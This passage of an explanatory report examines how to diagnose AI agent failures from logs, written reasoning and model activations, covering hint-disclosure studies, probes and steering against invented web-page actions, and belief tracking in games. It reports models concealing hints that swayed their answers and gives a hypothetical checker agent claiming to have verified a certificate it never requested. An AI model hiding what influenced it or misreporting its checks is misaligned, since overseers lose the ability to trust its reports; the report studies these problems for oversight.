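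On the second benchmark, AssistantBench, only 2 of 33 runs succeeded. Agents chose unsuitable tools in 48% of the failed runs and in neither successful run, so the researchers called tool choice a decisive failure mode. But even if successful runs had the same 48% rate, there would be about a one in four chance that neither of the two included an unsuitable tool. State tracking showed no link with failure here, but a link would have been very hard to detect with only two successes.

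Six airline runs succeeded even though the judge found that the agent had lost track of the facts. If the judge was right, these violations are useful because they are hidden faults that a benchmark of failed runs can't include.

### Written reasoning as a verbal report

When a judge decides why an agent did something, it relies partly on the agent's own explanation. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's explanations of their own actions.

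*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what influenced them, so they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that. As evidence, they noted that people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. They acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that because the experiments asked for explanations afterwards, they did not show that people could never report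 accurately.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based their reply on that last point. They argued that a report is trustworthy when people say what they are attending to during the task, or immediately after it, without being asked to explain themselves. A shopper asked for a reason after choosing may remember nothing relevant and have to infer one.

Reports under better conditions can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people revealed more about the steps of a decision when they spoke during it than afterwards. But thinking aloud has also changed people's accuracy in simple addition and in choices between gambles.

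Even a good report leaves things out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is reliable "only for what it positively contains". If the valve agent writes that it will ignore the certificate, this is evidence of a framing fault, but an agent that never mentions the certificate may still have taken it into account.

An agent's reasoning meets the timing condition when the agent writes it before acting. Asking the agent the next day why it chose Alder would be more like interviewing the shoppers. But Ericsson and Simon's conditions come from a theory of human short-term memory, and a language model may have nothing similar for its text to report. The text is also part of the model's working, because each new word depends on the words before it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a proposal to treat written reasoning as an "externalized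 computational state" rather than a message to a reader. On that view, the text could help produce an answer without describing how the model reached it.

Researchers test the reasoning in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers. They introduce an influence, such as a hint that one answer to a question is correct, and see whether the model follows it. When it does, they check whether the model's text mentions the hint. The results vary widely:

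| Models | Where researchers looked | Hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | reasoning | as little as 25% for some kinds of hint |
| DeepSeek-R1, on logic puzzles | reasoning | 94.6% of harmful hints, under 2% of helpful ones |
| Open-weight reasoning models (2026) | reasoning | 87.5% |
| The same open-weight models | final answer | 28.6% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the last two figures and cites the Anthropic study behind the first row. The puzzle results appear in the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026). The gap between 87.5% and 28.6% is a strong reason to log the reasoning as well as the replies. However, the 87.5% comes from counting keywords. A model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint changed its answer, so the true rate of disclosure could be lower.

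The difference between harmful and helpful hints makes hidden faults harder to find. A model seems more likely to discuss a hint that conflicts with its other reasoning than one that agrees with it. If the valve agent favours the first supplier on the list and that supplier happens to be the best, its log will probably describe a sound comparison and omit the order of the list.

Task difficulty also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model that has to write out the calculations for converting three quotations to a common price will probably record them accurately, but favouring the first supplier takes no calculation and may leave no trace. Models can also write too much, sometimes continuing to give reasons long after they have settled on an answer.

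The manufacturer can check whether a piece of reasoning mattered by changing it. *Lie to Me* describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. The manufacturer could change "lapsed" to "valid" in the valve agent's notes, as suggested earlier for the saved audit report. If the agent still orders from Birch, the sentence in its notes probably had little influence, unless the agent also remembers the lapse from the report itself.

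### What a log shows at each stage

A log therefore contains two kinds of evidence. The tool calls and their results are records of behaviour, as lookups are, while the reasoning is a report that may be incomplete or wrong. The amount of each kind available depends on the stage.

| Stage | Fault a full log can show | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | the agent restates the task without one of its conditions | it repeats a condition but gives it no weight |
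| Searching | it never requests a document, or the harness cuts the document short | it requests a document and overlooks a passage |
| Integrating | it misquotes a fact, adds up wrongly or contradicts an earlier step | it combines facts wrongly without writing anything down |
| Choosing | it names a different supplier from the one its comparison favours | something it doesn't mention, such as the order of a list, tips the choice |
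| Executing | it chooses Birch but enters Alder's number | a tool does something other than what it reports |
| Monitoring | it receives a confirmation with the wrong name and carries on | it reads the confirmation but doesn't compare it with its choice |

A log is most useful for checking an agent's account of its actions against the actions themselves. If the checker writes "I have verified the certificate" but never requested the audit report, the missing tool call proves the statement false, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know what the model was computing. If the checker opens the report and then approves Alder with the same sentence, the log can't show whether it missed the lapse or noticed it and approved the order anyway.

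## Inside a web agent that invents page elements

When a log can't show whether an agent missed a fact or noticed it and carried on, researchers with access to the model can examine its activations. Aghzal and colleagues did this with the web agent mentioned earlier, which tries to use buttons and search boxes that aren't on the page. It receives a list of the available actions, but about a third of the actions it attempts aren't on the list.

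Suppose the valve manufacturer's agent has to order from Birch through a purchasing site whose page has only three links: Catalogue, Suppliers and Orders. The agent tries to type "Birch" into a box labelled "Search suppliers", which doesn't exist. In the log, this looks like a fault in executing. The agent may have garbled one of the real links while copying it, or it may have decided to search before it considered what was on the page, in which case the fault lies earlier.

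### Three hundred episodes on live websites

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and the list of available actions. The prompt also included instructions, in capital letters, not to output anything outside the list. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning and one action. Across 300 episodes, it invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions.

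In one episode, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The model tried to type the car's name into a box with the text "Search make, model, or keyword". The list of page elements had no such box, but it did have a "Shop" link that would have opened the inventory.

Aghzal and colleagues count any action outside the list as invented. This would include a real link copied with a bracket missing, or a real search box that the list had left out. But the most common inventions were elements called Search, Explore or Find, which fit the agent's plan and don't look like copying errors.

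A simple program can catch these inventions without a probe by comparing each action with the list, and can then make the agent try again. This also makes the inventions good material for research. The labels in Who&When depended on experts' judgement about what would have happened, whereas here comparing each action with the list identifies the invented ones, though it doesn't explain why the agent invents them.

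### A signal before the first word

The model has 28 layers, and each adds its results to a running total of activations. The logit lens converts the running total after a given layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the late layers, this output converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find" when the agent was about to invent an element, and on text from the page when it was about to name a real one. Before an invention, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers ahead of the English one. This suggests that the model represented the general idea of searching before it produced a label, which a copying error would not explain.

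To find out how early signs of an invented element appear, the researchers trained probes at three points: the end of the prompt, the point where the model starts to specify the page element, and the start of the element's distinguishing text. They trained the probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80.

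Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, define the area under the curve (AUC) for faulty tool calls as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a probe gives two invented actions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three valid actions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The invented action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one invented and one valid action, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0.80 means that the invented action scores higher in 80% of such pairs, not that the probe classifies 80% of actions correctly.

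The signal was stronger at the two later points. By then, the model had written its sentence of reasoning and the type of action, so some of the signal may have come from that text. A person reading the log would also be suspicious if the agent had just written "TYPE" when the page had nowhere to type.

The log first shows the fault in the executing stage, when the invented name appears. But the result at the end of the prompt shows that something predicts the invention before the model has written anything. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has committed itself by then. If so, the fault belongs to choosing or to an earlier stage. The agent may have framed the task as a search, or may have failed to combine its plan with the list.

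This evidence isn't enough to justify the word "commitment", though. The activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so the probe might be detecting pages on which the model tends to go wrong, such as those without a search box, rather than a decision the model has already made. The researchers had to change the signal to show that it is part of the decision.

### Steering away from an invention

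A probe's weights together form a direction in the space of possible activations. To prevent inventions, the researchers steered the model in the opposite direction, which lowers the probe's score:

steered activations = original activations + α × *v*, where *v* = −(*w* ÷ σ) ÷ length of (*w* ÷ σ)

Here *w* is the list of probe weights. Training rescaled each activation by its usual spread, σ, and dividing by σ undoes this. Dividing by the length makes *v* one unit long, so α alone sets the strength of the push.

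The table shows how many inventions became valid actions and how many valid actions became inventions. Both counts are for the best layer at each of two points.

| Strength (α) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt: inventions corrected | 15% | 37% | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| End of the prompt: valid actions spoiled | 1% | 2% | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| Start of the element: inventions corrected | 44% | 76% | 85% | 49% | 0% |
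| Start of the element: valid actions spoiled | 0% | 3% | 7% | 30% | 97% |

Steering at the start of the element with a strength of 40 corrected 85% of inventions and spoiled 7% of valid actions. If the same rates held for all of the agent's actions, inventions would fall from 326 per 1,000 actions to about 95, and steering would have caused roughly half of those. Stronger steering damaged the model's output so badly that almost none of it was valid.

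The 85% is less precise than it looks because the percentages match only 41 inventions, 35 of which steering corrected. It is also the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. An action counts as corrected if it appears on the list, so an agent that clicked on "Careers" instead of the imaginary search box would qualify.

Still, steering shows that the direction influences the choice of element, which prediction alone could not show. Steering at the end of the prompt corrected 41% of inventions, so the probe is not just detecting difficult pages. But most inventions remained, and steering just before the model named the element corrected more than twice as many. The model may lean towards an invention after reading the prompt and settle on it only as it writes.

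### Searching for the parts responsible

Steering changes the activations as a whole, so it doesn't show which parts of the model produce the invented elements. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which transforms the activations at each position separately. Earlier research had traced some false statements to feed-forward networks whose output outweighed that of the attention heads. If the same were true here, reducing the networks' output and increasing the heads' output should make the agent invent fewer elements.

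The researchers first disturbed one component at a time while the agent was choosing valid actions. Disturbing most of them made little difference. Some disturbances produced names that were not on the list, but these were mostly garbage, such as "VA R-1000000000...", rather than the plausible search boxes the agent invents when undisturbed. So a component that causes errors when disturbed is not necessarily the source of the errors that occur naturally.

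They then tried dozens of combinations. The best one tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward networks. It corrected 8.9% of inventions but spoiled 2.4% of valid actions, so it would reduce inventions only from 326 to about 313 per 1,000 actions. Extending the change to the attention heads in layer 27 spoiled 27.6% of valid actions. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the computation is spread over many components that also do other work. Steering may succeed where these edits fail because it doesn't depend on finding the components.

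Activation patching asks a different question, namely which part of the prompt the invention depends on. The researchers applied it to cases in which the agent had invented an element whose text began with "Search":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in one part of the prompt, and measure how far the probability of "Search" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one layer and one position, and measure how much of the probability returns.

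| Part of the prompt with noise | Probability of "Search" | Largest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the element | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Task description | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Action list | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Noise in the action list halved the probability, while noise in the other two parts of the prompt hardly changed it. The list therefore contributes to the invention, but it is also much longer than the other parts, so noise there destroys more of the prompt.

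The large recovery is less informative because it came from restoring the complete activations in the last layer at the position where the model was about to write "Search", which should bring the word back almost by construction. Restoring only the attention output or only the feed-forward output of a layer recovered at most 0.08, which again suggests that no single component is responsible.

The best-known use of patching shows that a model's answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower depends on the tower's name. This leads directly to a further test, in which replacing the name with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Knowing that an invented page element depends on the action list doesn't show what to replace, because the cause could be the length of the list, a link that resembles a search box, or the absence of any link that fits the plan.

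The relevant part of the prompt also varies from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had chosen the same element before, so when noise hid the list, the agent could recover the element's name from its record of earlier actions. A test that changed only the list would wrongly suggest that the list hadn't mattered.

### No matching run

Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. The prompts that produce a valid action and an invented one usually differ in website, task and history, so they don't form such a pair.

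Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs of runs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the step again. The agent invented an element in 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the rest. By the next step, the original and changed runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. With differences this large, activations from one run could no longer be substituted for those from the other.

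The researchers treat this as a failure of the method, but the 38% are useful. Each of those cases is a pair of prompts that differ by one entry in the list, where the agent chose a valid action for one prompt and invented an element for the other. Patching could compare the two, at least for that single step. Even without access to activations, the experiment provides some evidence about the cause, since the agent often makes up a route when its preferred one disappears.

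A third obstacle is that the steering direction reflects the format of the list as well as the tendency to invent. When the researchers replaced the original list, written in the data format JSON, with a numbered list and had the model answer in the same style, the probes became much less accurate. Steering with the old direction corrected 58% of inventions instead of 85%, and still spoiled 7% of valid actions. But 58% is far more than any edit to components achieved, so part of the direction carries over to the new format. Training a probe on several formats at once might isolate that part.

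A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated invented page elements from valid actions had no clear connection to the failure.

### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal and colleagues explain these difficulties by distinguishing surface-level from trajectory-level failures. In one of their surface-level examples, an agent picks the right link to a tour of Hong Kong but leaves out a closing bracket. In their trajectory-level example, an agent asked to find a footballer's statistics on espn.com searches Google and clicks on the player's name, which takes it to Wikipedia. Each action is well formed, but the agent made the wrong decision about what to do.

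They argue that existing tools rely on three assumptions, all of which hold for a sentence-completion task but fail for trajectory-level failures:

- *Localizability*: a few components and positions in the text account for the behaviour.
- *Stationarity*: there is a stable baseline for comparison, although an agent's prompt changes after every action.
- *A closed system*: everything that matters happens inside the model. An agent can compute exactly the same thing on two days and fail only on the day when the website is down for maintenance.

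The researchers class invented elements as trajectory-level failures because the names are well formed and reflect a plan that doesn't fit the website. That is reasonable, but the three probes they use as evidence all read activations from the same step as the invention, so they locate the fault only a sentence or so earlier in the text, not on an earlier page. Previous steps may have contributed, as the researchers say, and they could test this by checking whether a probe at step 3 predicts an invention at step 5. They also acknowledge that some failures will fall between the two categories.

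### Probing success step by step

Other researchers have followed activations over whole runs. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. The agent sensibly went to the toilet and began searching the shelves, but then decided the roll was in a drawer that didn't exist. Labeling the whole run "failed" would also mark the good early steps as failures.

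They therefore needed a label for each step, which they got by having the agent finish the task many times from that point. Suppose the valve agent has just opened Alder's audit report. If it completes the purchase ten times from there and orders from Birch in eight of them, the step has a reward of 0.8. If the reward drops to 0.1 after the next step, that next step caused most of the failure, so the drop in reward measures how decisive a step is. The method requires an environment that researchers can restart from the middle of a run, which is easy in a text simulation but rarely possible on a live website.

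Kaur and colleagues then had to decide which rewards count as success. They used conformal prediction, which compares a new value with a set of known cases. Suppose the known cases are 19 successful steps and 19 failed ones:

fit with success = (successful steps with the same or a lower reward + 1) ÷ (19 + 1)

fit with failure = (failed steps with the same or a higher reward + 1) ÷ (19 + 1)

If 7 successful steps had a reward of 0.8 or less, a new step with a reward of 0.8 has a fit with success of 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. If no failed step had a reward that high, its fit with failure is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. The researchers call a step successful if its fit with success is at least 0.1 and its fit with failure is below 0.1, and the reverse for failures. A step with a middling reward may fit both groups and get neither label. The procedure limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided that new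 steps resemble the known ones and the known ones are labelled correctly.

The team first trained Llama-2-7B to act as an agent, then used these labels to train a separate probe for each step and layer. The table covers steps 2 to 10 and four of the model's layers.

| Environment | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated school science), familiar tasks | 83–100% |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 73–100%, with one result of 50% |
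| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 60–95% |

Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 test cases per step. If so, 60% means 12 correct answers out of 20, which could easily be luck.

Kaur and colleagues also used the labelled activations to steer the agent towards success. In ScienceWorld, they made one small change to the agent's activations at step 3, which raised performance by 1.1%. Running the agent several times and keeping the best result raised it by 2.8%, and one form of further training raised it by 6.8%. They call the steering results preliminary.

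### Difficult task or failing run?

The ScienceWorld probes were 100% accurate on familiar tasks at step 2. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether small agents would eventually fail with an AUC of up to 0.86 after a single round of interaction. Either these runs show signs of failure very early, or the probes are picking up which tasks the agents usually fail.

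*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates gives every attempt at a task the same score. Its AUC over all 20 runs is 0.90, which looks excellent, but it can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

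To control for task difficulty, they compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. In this comparison, probes on two open-weight models, read at points between the first and tenth turn, had average AUCs of only 0.51. For one model, the data were precise enough to rule out values above about 0.55. There may therefore be a weak early signal, but not a strong one.

Ruan and colleagues studied different agents and tasks, so this doesn't refute their findings. But because their AUC compares runs of different tasks, it doesn't show that the probe detected a run going wrong. The labels of Kaur and colleagues have the same problem, since the reward for an early step depends heavily on how hard the task is.

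A similar objection applies to the probe for invented elements. Because it compares different pages, it may only be recognising difficult ones. Repeating the same prompt would not help before the model starts writing, because identical prompts produce identical activations at that point. The steering result is a better answer, because if the probe only recognised difficult pages, there would be no reason to expect steering against its direction to correct the agent's choice.

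### Would a larger model be easier to explain?

One objection to Aghzal and colleagues' pessimism is that they tested a small open model with existing tools, which doesn't show the limits of the approach. They accept much of this. Their experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and they don't claim that no method could do better. But they think more careful use of the same tools will yield further partial insights, not a full explanation of how the agent decides.

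There is evidence that single actions are easier to read in larger models. Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect faulty tool calls in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUC was about 0.06 higher for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected other kinds, and did so better in the larger models. Larger models may represent "this call is wrong" more generally, which could make a probe less sensitive to the format of a list. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that researchers can read from a model's activations whether it is about to call a tool, and can reverse that decision by steering.

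Failure seems harder to predict for whole runs. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures became harder to predict as agents became more capable. The AUC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest model and no better than guessing for the two strongest. Those predictors used the agents' visible behaviour, so activations might still work better. But when the team probed the activations of two models, the early signal was no stronger in the one with 35 billion parameters, five times as many as the web agent's model, than in the other.

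The obstacles also differ in how much they depend on the model. A larger model might have a steering direction that still works when the format changes, and better tools might handle a computation spread over many components. Neither would make two runs on a live website comparable. Researchers need a saved copy of the site to do that, so they can change one link and keep everything else the same. A saved copy would help with a small model too.

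An agent's owner can use a steering direction that nobody can explain, as long as it works, but it could weaken without warning. If the valve manufacturer redesigned the list of actions, steering would correct fewer invented page elements and spoil just as many valid actions as before. To detect this, the manufacturer would have to measure the correction rate again after every redesign.

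## A value the model represents but does not use

The probes for invented page elements could predict an error, but they didn't show what a better decision would have taken into account. A model of choice can show this. In the button game, the fitted variables described how closely an agent's answers followed the evidence. Two other studies define similar variables and then look for them inside language models.

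### Two reasons to try something new

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a video game about combining elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air. Water and fire make steam, which players can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything, so guessing at random soon stops working.

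Within 500 attempts, GPT-4o discovered 35 elements on average and Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, compared with 42 for people. Two models trained to reason at length discovered more, with 85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 177 for OpenAI's o1. The human data come from 29,493 players who made about 159 attempts each, so 42 may understate what people would find in 500 attempts.

A player might choose an element for either of two reasons. The first is *uncertainty*, meaning how little the player has tried it:

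uncertainty of an element = √(log *T* ÷ (*t* + 1))

Here *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* is how many of them used the element. After 100 attempts, an element used once has an uncertainty of 1.52, and one used nine times has an uncertainty of 0.68.

The second reason is *empowerment*, or how many new combinations an element opens up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. A pair of elements gets its value from what it might produce:

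empowerment of a pair = probability that it works × sum of (probability of each result × empowerment of that result)

If we measure an element's empowerment by the number of elements it leads to, "human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. A pair that can only produce "human" and has an even chance of working is therefore worth 0.5 × 83, or 41.5, while a pair that is certain to produce "alien" is worth 1. The researchers took their estimates from a neural network built for an earlier study of human players, and adjusted them after each success or failure.

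A regression then estimated how much each quantity influenced the choice of elements. People balanced the two, while GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty. These models tended to pick the elements they had used least, and what an element might lead to had little effect on their choices. When their output was made more random, they repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried also failed.

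The regression can't show why empowerment had so little influence. The models may never have computed which elements were promising, or they may have computed this and not used it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because a model often uses the same numbers for several things. Imagine a model with only two activations, which represents a price by adding (1, 0), a delivery date by adding (0, 1) and a certificate by adding (−1, −1). Neither number stands for the certificate alone, but an autoencoder could give all three their own features:

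- price = the first activation, or 0 if it is negative
- delivery = the second activation, or 0 if it is negative
- certificate = minus the average of the two, or 0 if that is negative

If the activations are (−3, −3), only the certificate feature is active, with a value of 3. Multiplying its pattern, (−1, −1), by 3 restores the original activations. The method depends on the model representing few things at once. If it represents a price and a certificate equally strongly, their patterns partly cancel and the autoencoder can't recover both.

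An autoencoder learns such rules from examples by minimising a total:

reconstruction error + λ × feature activity

The first term rewards the autoencoder for restoring the activations accurately, and the second rewards it for using few features. Autoencoders are usually much wider than the activations they describe, and *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) mentions some with up to 16 million features. Pan and colleagues used 8,192, the same as the number of activations in each layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They set λ to only 0.000001 because higher values made the reconstruction much worse. With so few features and so small a penalty, training did little to make the autoencoder represent each concept with its own feature.

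In every layer, the researchers looked for the features that correlated most strongly with uncertainty, with empowerment and with the model's choice. This table shows the layer where each correlation peaked.

| | Uncertainty | Choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 7 | 15 | 22 |

They then switched off the best features one at a time. In the larger model, switching off the empowerment feature made choices depend even less on empowerment. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid moves for a regression.

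The smaller model gave clearer results. Without the uncertainty feature, its choices depended much less on uncertainty and it discovered far fewer elements. Its choices hardly changed without the empowerment feature.

### Did the model decide too early?

Pan and colleagues conclude that Llama settles on a choice in its early layers, before it has processed empowerment. But in their own ablation, switching off a feature in layer 72 changed how the larger model chose, so layer 1 can't have settled the choice.

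The order of the layers may instead reflect how hard each quantity is to compute. Uncertainty is little more than a count of how often an element appears in the game's history, which is in the prompt. Computing empowerment requires knowing what the element is and what people make with it. Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, so a layer 1 feature that correlates with the chosen element may just be responding to its name. In the smaller model, the correlation with the choice peaked almost halfway through the layers.

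The correlations are also weak evidence that these features represent the two values. If all 8,192 features were pure noise, the best of them would still correlate at about 0.17 with any target over 500 attempts. An irrelevant feature could correlate more strongly than that, because uncertainty changes gradually during a game, and so would any feature that tracked the length of the history.

The ablation result is also inconclusive, because a model that can no longer name a valid pair may have lost either the information about which elements are new or the ability to read its list of elements. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to switch off other features in layer 2 and check whether the model still made valid moves.

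A weaker version of the conclusion is more plausible. A result from layer 72 can't reach the first 71 layers unless the model writes something down, after which every layer can use it. That would help explain why reasoning models did so much better. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly went back over its past attempts and possible pairs, while GPT-4o moved quickly to a final choice. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, and even hinting at the right strategy, didn't significantly improve its results.

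A model can write down a value without using it. On its 200th attempt, DeepSeek-R1 described "continent" as a big element and considered several pairs that included it. It then tried combining city and water to make a port or harbour, but the combination produced nothing.

### What newer models do

All these models date from 2024 or January 2025. A more recent test of exploration is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a person playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports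 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with an adapter from its provider.

Part of the earlier weakness came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. It solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. An agent that has no record of what it has tried will explore badly even if it chooses well at each step.

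Some reasoning models still explore less than their stated intentions suggest. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports that models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, their stated intentions and choices began to match. Without the tool, the models may not have represented which options were uncertain, which is a different fault from representing the uncertainty and not using it.

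### Beliefs about an opponent

The second study, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), follows a belief through a model's written reasoning. Co-author Chaipat Tirapongprasert ran the experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

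The model's input included the last ten rounds and a note that the game had a 70% chance of continuing, but not which of five opponents it faced. Three opponents ignored the model's moves, so defecting was always the best reply to them. The other two were tit for tat, which copied the model's previous move, and grim, which cooperated until the model defected once and then always defected. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation averages 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points, while constant defection averages 5 + 0.7 × (1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 7.3.

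To decode the model's belief, the researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and added a multiple-choice question about the opponent's type. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, then did the same for its next move. This method needs no training on labelled examples, unlike a probe. However, the question could prompt a conclusion the model would not otherwise have reached.

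| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Beliefs usually changed before actions did. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, the model became sure of the opponent's strategy about 34 sentences into its reasoning and switched to defecting within about five more. Across all the games, a change in belief predicted the next change in action better than a change in action predicted the next change in belief. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning for the opponent that always defected and 88% of the way through for tit for tat. The action typically settled at 98%, so the model doesn't seem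 to decide too early.

This order doesn't prove that the belief caused the action. The model usually reviewed the history, identified the opponent, and then calculated payoffs, so the action would come last in any case. Tirapongprasert also deleted individual sentences and measured the effect on the model's later predictions, which shows that some of the text mattered. A more direct test would be to insert a false conclusion about the opponent and check whether the model acted on it.

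A good move could also come from a wrong belief. The model rarely recognised the random opponent but still played well against it, because it tended to defect when unsure. The 88% for grim is even more misleading, because once the model has defected against grim, defecting again is the best reply. A score for each round therefore counts the later defections as good moves, even though the model's first defection triggered the punishment.

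Reasoning hurt the model's play against tit for tat, halving its chance of making the best move, which was to cooperate. Part of the problem was that the model did not always act on its belief about the opponent. It identified tit for tat in 51% of rounds but cooperated with a probability of only 35%. Even if it cooperated only in rounds where it had identified the opponent correctly, it must have defected in nearly a third of those rounds.

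In the other rounds, the model's final belief was wrong. Das and Dube report that in 94.6% of these, it had held the right answer earlier and then abandoned it. The figure overstates the problem, because the belief often switched back and forth and one correct reading among dozens was enough to count.

The belief may have been reasonable, since after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. The model could have tested which one it faced by cooperating, which would lose 1 point in that round. If the opponent was playing tit for tat, returning to cooperation was worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. So some of these rounds contain a search failure, in which the model didn't make the move that would have given it more information.

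The study also looked for ideas the model never wrote down, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a given layer make more likely later on. In one round, "exploit" appeared in the lens output 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. Words such as "vulnerable" and "sucker" appeared in the lens output but not in the reasoning in 96.9% of rounds. But the researchers checked the top 20 words at every position, so some would turn up by chance. They also did not test whether removing these ideas changed the moves. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens a real advance but warns against reading too much into such results after the fact.

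### Representing and using

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a model's judgement as two steps, either of which can fail. The model first encodes the facts in its activations, then uses them to produce an answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one. This is far above chance and suggests that the second step failed.

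A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a probe that predicted whether models' answers were correct, with slightly higher accuracy than always guessing the more common result. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of the answers. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may also be reconstructing something from the prompt that the model itself never worked out.

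Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the two failures together. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small grid. They used probes to estimate what it believed about its situation and inferred from its moves how much it valued each outcome. This let them divide the value it lost into two parts:

expected loss = loss from acting against its own beliefs + loss from being unsure of the situation

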